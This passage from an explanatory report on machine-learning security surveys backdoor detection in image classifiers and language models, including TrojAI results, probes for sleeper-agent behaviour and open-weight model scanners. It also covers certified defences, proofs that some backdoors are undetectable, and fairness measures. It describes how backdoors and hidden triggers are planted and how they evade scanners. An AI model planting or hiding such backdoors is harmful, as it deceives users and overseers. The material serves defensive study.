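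Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and they need changes of size 96, 101, 88, 105, 110, 94, 99, 102, 107 and 15. The median is 100. The distances from it are 4, 1, 12, 5, 10, 6, 1, 2, 7 and 85, and the median of those is 5.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes this figure comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data, and gives 8.15. The last class is then

85 / 8.15 ≈ 10.4

units from the median, far beyond the threshold of 2. The next most unusual value on the low side, 88, is only 1.5 units away. The detector would flag the model and name the tenth class as the attacker's target. Using medians matters here, because a single extreme value would distort an average and an ordinary standard deviation.

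The test assumes that the trigger is small and works on every class. If the trigger affects only one class, such as stop signs, the detector has to search each pair of source and target classes, and ten classes make 90 pairs. Purdue University's K-Arm works on one candidate trigger at a time and moves to whichever is shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods. SRI International's TopoTrigger favours patches in one piece over scattered dots, because a real trigger is more likely to be a single object.

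Searching takes even longer for object detectors, which look for many objects in one picture. One TrojAI round allowed ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners would have needed about 50 hours. Purdue's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early and considering only polygon-shaped patches. That restriction is reasonable for stickers on physical objects, but a scanner that considers only polygons will miss a trigger that tints the whole scene.

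Text needs a different kind of search because there are no intermediate values between two words. Purdue's DBS starts with a weighted mixture of every entry in the model's dictionary (30,522 entries for the language model BERT). It follows gradients to adjust the mixture and gradually forces most of the weight onto one entry. Forcing it too early tends to trap the search on a word that isn't the trigger. PICCOLO, from the same group, finds likely trigger words and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, without trying to recover the exact trigger. Its ROC-AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 models.

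A person can inspect a recovered trigger, unlike a probability, but doing so is not always useful. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify triggers from the images that each entry had recovered. For one entry, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture laid over the whole picture.

Attackers can also make a trigger harder to find. GRASP, an attack that TrojAI researchers designed as a test, changes how the model responds to inputs near the trigger, so that following gradients no longer leads to it. It evaded gradient-based detectors without making the backdoor less effective.

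### Results by type of model

The table compares the best scores that Reese and colleagues give for the two approaches in nine rounds. All figures are ROC-AUC.

| Models tested | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text models, three tasks | January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
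| Object detectors, more varied | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, randomised setting | August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | None given | 1.00 |

"Related methods" is a broad term that includes methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. For the game-playing agents, SRI measured how strongly each part of the scene affected the agent's choices and found that backdoored agents had lost their aversion to walking into lava.

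Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew. The table supports this for varied object detectors and perhaps for language models, but in several other rounds weight analysis did as well or better with much less computation. The programme's own researchers suggest screening models with weight analysis, then checking the suspicious ones with trigger inversion, which would suit an organisation with many models to check.

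The two object-detection rounds show how much the scores depend on the test. The first round used two network designs and one dataset, while the second used several of each. A simple classifier of model weights scored 0.96 in the first round but only 0.52 in the second.

### Tuned to the test

A detector can overfit by memorising peculiarities of its training models, or by specialising in the kind of trigger used in one round. The testers checked for both in the early image rounds. Detectors usually did better on the training models than on hidden ones, which indicates some memorising. But they did about as well on the holdout set as on the test set, so the teams don't seem to have gained much from repeated submissions.

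A bigger problem was that detectors were often specialised to the kind of model they were built for. The testers ran detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on the models from all three, which were all image classifiers. One team's second-round detector did well on the second round, badly on the third (though slightly better than other detectors), and poorly on the fourth. That team's later detectors worked better across rounds, but another team's fourth-round detector failed on both earlier rounds. Adapting a method from images to text took substantial new work every time.

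The testers later found that the detectors were often insensitive to the network design and the source of the data, but sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and features of the trigger. The owner of a downloaded model may not know any of these three. The analysis also covered only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of settings, since one round had about 900 million and the testers had around 300 models.

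Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that different teams' detectors picked up different signs of a backdoor. The advantage was less reliable on holdout models.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

Some alarms come from weaknesses that nobody planted, which TrojAI called natural trojans. A classifier trained on images in which schools often have football pitches and military bases rarely do may label any site with a pitch as a school. An opponent could then hide a base by building a pitch on it.

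The testers looked for such weaknesses among clean models that at least half the teams had called backdoored. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In several rounds, the misjudged models had received stronger adversarial training than other clean models, and in some rounds many of them shared one dataset. Neither pattern held in every round. Even when many detectors misjudge a model, that doesn't prove it has a natural trojan, since the detectors may share a flaw.

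In a more direct experiment, testers searched for patches that would fool the road-sign classifiers of September 2022. They placed patches of three sizes on the sign or in the background and measured the share of test images on which each patch changed the classifier's answer. Large patches almost always worked on clean models, partly because a patch that covers most of a sign hides it. The planted triggers were small patches on the sign, so the relevant comparison is with other patches of that kind. Excluding searches that rediscovered a planted trigger, none of these exceeded an 80% attack success rate, while planted triggers almost always worked. Black squares and random noise changed the answer much less often than optimised patches, so the presence of a patch alone didn't explain the effect.

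Backdoor detectors can use that gap, but it isn't always so wide. ODSCAN found ordinary adversarial patches that worked more than half the time on object detectors, while its reconstructed triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. It also had to use the model's confidence in each detected object to tell the two apart.

Purdue's Ex-Ray checks whether a suspected trigger merely imitates a normal difference between two classes. It finds the smallest group of neurons whose activity, when swapped between images of the two classes, also swaps the model's answers. If the suspected trigger acts mainly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

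Dismissing a natural trojan makes sense in a competition about planted backdoors, but the model's owner might still want to know about it. The testers trained a classifier on satellite photographs and found that its error rate on military sites was very different for photographs taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. They tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates the result somewhat, and photographs from that hour may differ in other ways. An opponent could still exploit this sort of weakness without tampering with the model.

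### Why language models defeat exhaustive search

Neural Cleanse can check an image classifier because the classifier has a short list of possible outputs, which a language model lacks. There are also too many possible triggers to test them all. BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows about 2.6 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. A computer that tested a million a second would need more than 800 million years, and TrojAI's triggers for large language models could be longer than five tokens. A list of sequences also wouldn't properly cover triggers that depend on meaning.

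However, a search doesn't have to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested several backdoor attacks and found that words substituted for the original triggers also produced harmful replies. Their position in the prompt hardly mattered. More inputs can therefore reveal the backdoor, although an attacker can reduce their number by training the model to behave normally on inputs that almost match the trigger.

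Purdue's BAIT looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. In its tests, a backdoored model had learned to produce a fixed sentence, such as "Michael! He is the best!" Given the first word, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger. So BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply to many ordinary prompts, and checks whether the same continuation follows with high probability every time. This takes tens of thousands of tests instead of 10²².

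BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods. It scored 1.00 in TrojAI's April 2024 round, and again on a revised version of the round without any tuning. An SRI method that looks for unusually well-memorised text also scored 1.00.

Those perfect scores come from tests on 12 models. If six had backdoors, a detector that misses one backdoored model in ten would still have a 53% chance of catching all six. The backdoors were also of the kind BAIT assumes, which make the model output a fixed phrase. If a backdoor instead makes a model write insecure code that differs each time, there is no fixed phrase for BAIT to find. These limits are probably why Reese and colleagues can report perfect scores and still describe large language models as a "security crisis" in the same document.

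The testers had also included only backdoors that worked on more than 95% of triggered prompts. They later ran the best detectors on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors, left over from building the round. Four detectors that had scored perfectly on the official models got widely varying scores on these, and the worst did about as well as chance. This is a serious weakness, because a less reliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try many times, though 12 models are too few to rank the detectors.

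An earlier round on question answering gave a different result. The testers measured how closely the model's answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's. Official models had to score above 0.75, while most of the leftover models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Yet the detectors' median drop in ROC-AUC on the leftover models was under 0.05. Less reliable backdoors are therefore not always harder to find, and the two results may differ because of what each detector relies on.

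### Probes inside the model

A linear probe tests whether a model's internal activity shows that a backdoor has been set off. After each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers *h* that summarises the text so far. TrojAI's researchers collected *h* for prompts that set off a backdoor and for prompts that didn't, and subtracted one average from the other:

*d* = mean of *h* (backdoor active) − mean of *h* (backdoor inactive).

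For a new prompt, the probe computes *d* · *h*, which is high if the activity resembles that of the first group.

Researchers built probes for every backdoor in 40 language models. Using the best layer for each backdoor, they got an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The result depended mainly on how they had planted the backdoor. The average was 0.998 when the attacker's phrase came straight after the trigger in the training text, and 0.865 when it came at a random later point. All these figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer after seeing the scores.

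A probe might succeed just by detecting the trigger word. To check this, the researchers ended some of the harmless prompts with the last word of the real trigger. Probes on the model's raw input then did no better than chance. Probes on later layers worked as well as before, so they were detecting something the model had computed. Performance levelled off after about the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

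Most of the apparent link between more reliable backdoors and easier detection came from the method used to plant them. The correlation between attack success rate and ROC-AUC was 0.82 across both planting methods, but only 0.48 and −0.20 within the individual methods.

However, these probes need examples of the trigger, which the owner of a suspicious model lacks. They also do less than the detectors, testing only whether a given prompt has set off a known backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that researchers built from general pairs of contrasting statements, with no information about the trigger. These probes detected imminent bad behaviour in sleeper-agent models with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, so it remains uncertain whether the same probes would work on backdoors planted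 by someone else.

Another way to look inside a model is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activity as thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once. TrojAI's researchers looked for a feature for the trigger "playfully" in a question-answering model, but couldn't distinguish the trigger from a harmless word, "talkative". *LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. Its features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing some features further along in the model did suppress the switch.

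### Scanners for downloaded models

In February 2026, Microsoft announced research towards a scanner for open-weight language models. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training text. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains, it prompts the model to produce poisoned text it has memorised, looks for strings that keep recurring, and ranks them by their effects on the model's attention and output. It requires no retraining and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal.

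The scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. That uncertainty is important for someone checking a public library with thousands of models.

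The method also needs the weights and the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, so a customer who can access a model only through a company's interface can't use it. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* adds that the scanner doesn't repair the models it flags, and the main option is to discard them.

The central assumption of Microsoft's scanner holds less well when the trigger is a meaning instead of a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. One of the 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. Comparing the model's internal activity with a second model's made this text stand out, although the text would not have triggered the backdoor. The experiment tested only the sampling step, not the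 whole scanner.

Backdoors are easier to find when the search space is smaller. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks add-ons for image generators, which users download to give pictures a particular style or subject. It tests every token in the vocabulary for suspicious effects. The evaluation included 120 clean add-ons for each applicable attack setting, trained in the same way as the backdoored ones, a control that many other evaluations lack. The scanner flagged none of these clean add-ons, so it wasn't just detecting the attackers' training settings. Many neighbours of the trigger also set off the backdoor, as they did in language models.

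Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for the trigger without running the model. The method computes a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. It needs no collection of models with known histories, which avoids one of the main drawbacks of TrojAI's weight analysis. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

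Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who freezes part of the model while planting the backdoor and fills that part with something else. The method found the trigger in none of the 16 models attacked this way. In eight of them the filling was random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. In the other eight, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but the method keeps only the highest score in the whole model, and another token scored higher elsewhere. Khilar diagnoses this failure but doesn't fix it.

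## What can be proved about attacks and defences

A defence that survives testing may have faced only weak attacks. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. Researchers have found such proofs for small changes to an input and for limited amounts of poisoned data. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test.

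### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a guarantee of robustness. To classify a photograph, the owner makes many copies, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ* to every colour value in each one, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. Earlier researchers had proposed the method with looser guarantees, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

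Let *p*₁ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change with an ℓ₂ length below

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can alter the winner. The inverse normal function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With *σ* = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

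The proof works because altering the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies a little, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary between the two labels, at right angles to the attacker's change. Even for that classifier, a change of length *d* lowers the winning label's probability from *p*₁ only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. With *p*₁ = 0.9 and *σ* = 0.5, the probability falls to one half when *d* is 0.5 × 1.28, which is 0.64 again. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to a network of any size.

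The owner has to estimate the two probabilities by sampling. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the owner can conclude only that *p*₁ is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2*σ*. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more noise or many more copies, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

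### What the distance means

The guarantee is real but covers only a small part of what an attacker might do. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.64 could move one value by 163 of the 255 brightness steps, or 100 values by 16 steps each. The same length spread evenly over all 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph would move each by less than half a step. The standard ImageNet attacks described earlier may move every value by four steps, for a total length of about 6.1, and a sticker of 50 by 50 pixels could reach a length of 87.

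A certificate also shows only that a model's answer stays the same, and that answer could be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. Apart from the small sampling error, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attacks within that radius, while accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound.

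The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. The 2022 method uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Hedayatnia and colleagues observed that the diffusion model makes errors in estimating the noise, and trained the classifier on the worst errors they could find.

| ℓ₂ radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Denoising, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
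|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

Progress since 2019 has been substantial. The lead over the 2022 method is less certain, because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, giving a margin of error of about nine points either way. In their column, the models in the top two rows had 79% clean accuracy, and the model in the bottom two rows had 68%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still describes smoothing as certifying only against small attacks and reducing clean accuracy.

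The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the same comparison was 63.4% at a radius of 0.5. The adversarially trained models in Bunzel's survey averaged 76.4% accuracy against attacks of that size. Some of the gap probably comes from requiring a proof, though the networks also differ.

### Certificates from a single pass

Smoothing is slow because each answer takes thousands of runs. The main alternative is to build a network whose output cannot change sharply when its input changes slightly. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, a change of length *d* moves each class score by at most *d*. Such a change therefore cannot alter the answer if the top class leads by more than 2*d*, and the owner can read the lead from one ordinary run. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of these designs, which are named after the Lipschitz constant,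 a limit on how fast a function can change.

These networks used to do badly on large datasets. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales them up to a billion weights and reports usable results on ImageNet. It trains and tests a separate model at each of two radii: 36/255 (about 0.14), which is usual for this approach, and 1, which is common in work on smoothing. Scores at the smaller radius are not comparable with smoothing scores at 0.5 or 1.

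*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a far better result than any of these, with 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ₁ radius of 3, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. But it replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each image, and real networks are only roughly linear there. Unless the approximation error also has a proven limit, the figure is an estimate of robustness and shouldn't count as a guarantee.

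### Voting over parts of the training data

A similar vote can protect against poisoning. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi split the training data into separate parts and train one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so an attacker who adds or removes one example doesn't move the others and affects only one model.

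Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph of a road sign, with 150 votes for "stop", 60 for "speed limit" and 40 for other signs. In the worst case, each added or removed example turns one "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the gap by two, so 45 changes produce a tie at 105 votes each. If ties go to "stop", up to 45 changes cannot alter the answer. Otherwise, the guarantee covers up to 44. Altering an existing example counts as two changes because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part of the training data.

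The proof holds however cleverly the poison is designed, and it does not require the original data to be clean. But it applies to one input at a time, so a certificate for a photograph of a stop sign does not cover a photograph of the same sign with a sticker on it, which needs a separate vote.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 changes to the training data on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 20 on a set of German road signs and nine on CIFAR-10. Splitting the training data into more parts means the attacker has to corrupt more models, but it also leaves less data for each model. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so splitting them 250 ways would leave 200 per model. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can learn from all the images and only the labels need splitting. The guarantee then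 rises to 176 changed labels for the road signs and more than 300 for CIFAR-10.

### Why this is hard for language models

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. To guarantee an answer against 250 added documents, a vote would need at least 500 models that all agree. Their largest model had 13 billion weights and trained on about 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text among 500 models would give each one 520 million tokens, enough for only 26 million weights by the same rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight. The owner would also have to run all 500 models for every answer.

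Text generation poses a further problem because each token depends on the ones before it, so changing one token can alter everything that follows. If the models vote on whole sentences rather than on individual tokens, they may split their votes between different wordings of the same answer.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, made the method work for fine-tuning, where datasets are small. They divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, they certified that an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning.

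On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation. All 500 copies also started from the same pretrained model, so the certificate gives no protection if that model was already poisoned.

Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish between guaranteeing that poison cannot change a model's output at all and guaranteeing that it cannot cause a particular harmful output, which is easier. If someone asks how to clean a kitchen surface, poison that changes the first word of the reply does no harm, but poison that adds advice to mix bleach with ammonia could be lethal. With 20 models trained on human preferences, the simplest vote could guarantee that about six tokens would stay unchanged if one example was altered, but less than one token if nine were.

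The vote did better against real attacks than the proofs guarantee. When an existing attack poisoned 10% of the preference data, the vote cut the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. This is a test result rather than a guarantee, because the attack used far more poison than the certificates covered and nobody had adapted it to the vote.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

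Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get whatever decision it wants by altering any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank may test the model in any way that takes a feasible amount of computing. Their theorems cover two kinds of tester.

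A black-box tester can only submit applications and see the decisions. To hide a backdoor from this tester, the company adds a digital signature check to an ordinary classifier. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The tampered model checks whether part of each application is a valid signature for the rest, and a valid signature triggers the backdoor. The bank cannot forge a signature, so it will never find an application on which the tampered and original models disagree.

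The signature-based backdoor works on any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, so retraining may not remove the backdoor. But the construction does not hide the signature check, and someone who examined the network's structure might notice it.

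A white-box tester sees everything, even the random numbers used in training. The theorem for this tester covers a simpler network, with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. The company follows the agreed procedure except that it draws the hidden weights from a distribution with a repeating pattern in one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the decision.

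Telling those weights from honest random ones would mean solving a lattice problem of the kind cryptographers use to design codes that resist quantum computers. The bank would find nothing by checking all the training data, because the data is clean. But anyone who sees one application before and after the alteration can recover the key by subtracting one version from the other.

### What the theorem leaves open

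The white-box proof does not cover deep networks trained in the usual way, where gradient descent then changes the initial random weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether the hidden pattern could survive this training, and whether a backdoor could be both invisible to a white-box tester and impossible for observers to copy. Both theorems also assume that the attacker controls the training, so they do not cover someone who only plants a few web pages.

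The result shows that undetectable backdoors can exist. Backdoors planted by ordinary methods can still be detectable, and TrojAI's detectors found many of them. The result matters most to buyers who hope to use a scanner to clear models from untrusted suppliers. Unless the cryptographic assumptions are false, no scanner can do that for every model.

Later work has narrowed the gaps. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the white-box method to modern image networks. In one CIFAR-10 test, the trigger made the backdoored model classify ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a clean model. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs was 91% instead of 94%, which a tester with a clean model for comparison might notice. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however much computing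 it uses. NIST's 2025 guidance (Vassilev et al.) attributes the same property to the 2022 backdoors, calling them "information-theoretically" undetectable, but the 2022 proofs hold only against testers with limited computing.

If the company supplies only computing power, the bank could choose the random numbers itself and require a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training program. Producing that proof takes a lot of computation, and this approach doesn't help a customer who is also paying for the company's expertise in designing the model.

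### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to make a backdoor useless without knowing whether it exists. The 2022 paper suggests randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of an input so that a small alteration can't change the result much. However, an attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a trigger that needs a larger alteration. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, so that the noisy copies all produce the same wrong answer.

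Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this by querying the model on inputs far from the suspicious one. In a simplified version, the correct answer is a linear function of the input, so the answer for *x* equals the answer for *x* + *r* minus the answer for *r*. The defender picks *r* at random, queries the model on *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts. Each query on its own is a random input, so the attacker cannot have prepared for it. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the median of many repeats is almost certainly right.

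The method needs no access to the weights and assumes nothing about the model beyond its measured accuracy, but it does require the correct answers to follow a suitable rule. The proofs cover answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and a family that includes shallow decision trees. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every distribution of data. Nobody has found a comparable rule for recognising road signs or answering questions in English, so the result is a proof of principle and still far from a tool for cleaning language models.

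### Catching the trigger in use

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. Their answer comes from a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest model.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger, but disagrees with the honest model on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
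4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input, or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to work out which.

Choosing the trigger at random matters because an attacker who could pick it could start from a model that already had an odd exception and move that exception elsewhere. The clean and backdoored models would then look identical.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*V*. *V* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the type of model can label in every possible combination. The defender trains fresh models on small random samples of the suspect model's answers and has them vote on the input. The samples are unlikely to include an input where the backdoor changes the answer, so the vote usually recovers the answer the model would give without the backdoor. If the vote differs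 from the suspect model's answer, the defender rejects the input.

With realistic limits on computing power, the same strategy works for any type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. It fails for general computer circuits, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker can then scramble the model so that the exception for the trigger looks like the rest of the model.

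Decision trees show that defence can be easier than learning. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 30 tests deep receives about one in a billion of them. Changing the answer for a single trigger input generally requires a very deep leaf in either the clean tree or the backdoored one, and random inputs rarely reach that depth in a clean tree of moderate size. The defender only has to run the tree once on each input and reject the input if its leaf is too deep.

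Christiano and colleagues had not found a natural type of model that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, though they name shallow circuits as a candidate. Large neural networks are flexible enough to contain scrambled programs, so the negative result applies to them in the worst case, but this does not settle whether it applies to the networks that ordinary training produces.

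### Backdoors planted through labels

An attacker who can only poison data has less freedom. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the hidden rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, then the model has learned it from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

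Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights matched the theory. When the secret key was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. Neither did better than chance when the key was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

This does not contradict the 2022 theorem, whose attacker works through the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko's proof also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised around the secret. The larger practical limit is that the defender needs a representative set of triggered examples. Someone who has just downloaded a model has none, and Kaneko points out that access to the weights doesn't provide them. Kaneko's theorem is therefore more useful after an attack has been discovered, when investigators have real examples and want to block every variation of the trigger.

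### NIST's view of the limits

Vassilev and colleagues conclude that many machine learning tasks have no algorithm that has been proved secure, so designing defences is "inherently ad hoc and fallible". They cite a proof by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so adding a detector does not avoid the difficulty of classification. They find certified defences against poisoning encouraging, but want versions that handle more complex models, several kinds of data and inputs unlike the training data.

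Certification has been compared with formal verification, which engineers use to prove that aircraft software and cryptographic code behave as intended. Formal verification is expensive, so it is mostly used where regulators require it. To apply it to neural networks, researchers would have to extend the methods to much larger systems that change often.

For language models, Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The result does not guarantee that an attacker can find the prompt, so Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing before release, which can make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. Where the stakes are high, they advise organisations to consider safeguards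 beyond adversarial testing.

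## Evaluating fairness and reliability

Suppose a company uses a classifier to screen job applicants. Of 1,000 qualified applicants, 100 belong to a minority group, and the classifier correctly accepts 80% of everyone. An update then lowers the rate for the minority group to 60% and changes nothing for the others. The overall rate becomes

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%.

A manager who watches only the average sees a two-point drop, which could easily be chance. But the classifier now rejects 20 more qualified people, all from the same group of 100, which raises that group's risk of wrongful rejection from 20% to 40%.

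Averages can hide unreliability in the same way. A model that is right 80% of the time may always solve the same 80% of tasks, or it may have a 20% chance of failing each task. Either problem can arise without an attack, though an attacker can cause or worsen both.

### Two measures that conflict

Statistical parity means that a classifier selects the same share of each group, regardless of who is qualified. The statistical parity difference is the gap between two groups' selection rates. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) also describes a version that uses the ratio of the rates. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's.

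Equalised odds requires equal error rates across groups. Qualified people should have the same chance of acceptance in both groups, and the same goes for unqualified people. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, measure the gap in acceptance rates between groups for qualified and for unqualified people, and use the larger gap as their score. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, measure only the gap among qualified people. Both papers shorten their measure to "EOD", so readers need to know which one a score refers to.

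A classifier usually can't satisfy both standards. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *T* the share of qualified people the classifier accepts, and *F* the share of unqualified people it accepts. The group's selection rate is

*qT* + (1 − *q*)*F*.

If a classifier accepts a share *T* of qualified people and a share *F* of unqualified people in both groups, the groups' selection rates differ by (*q*₁ − *q*₂)(*T* − *F*), where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the shares of each group that are qualified. This difference is zero only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, which makes it useless. With *T* = 80%, *F* = 10%, and groups that are 60% and 40% qualified, the selection rates are 52% and 38%. To close the gap, the company would have to treat equally qualified people differently depending on their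 group.

The conflict appears in the three datasets that Chan and Tong use. The favourable label is more common for one gender than the other by 9.7 percentage points in German credit records, 17.7 in data on drug use, and 12.9 in data on criminal defendants in Florida. A perfect classifier would have no gap in error rates but would reproduce all of those gaps in selection rates. It would also fail the four-fifths rule on the credit and drug-use datasets.

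Equal error rates are the more natural goal if the labels are correct, but labels are sometimes wrong. In the Florida data, known as COMPAS, the reoffending label records whether police arrested a person again within two years. If police watch one group more closely, that group will seem to reoffend more, and a classifier with equal error rates will reproduce the difference in its predictions. Choosing a measure therefore requires judging how the data were produced, which can't be calculated from the data alone.

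### Poisoning that targets a group
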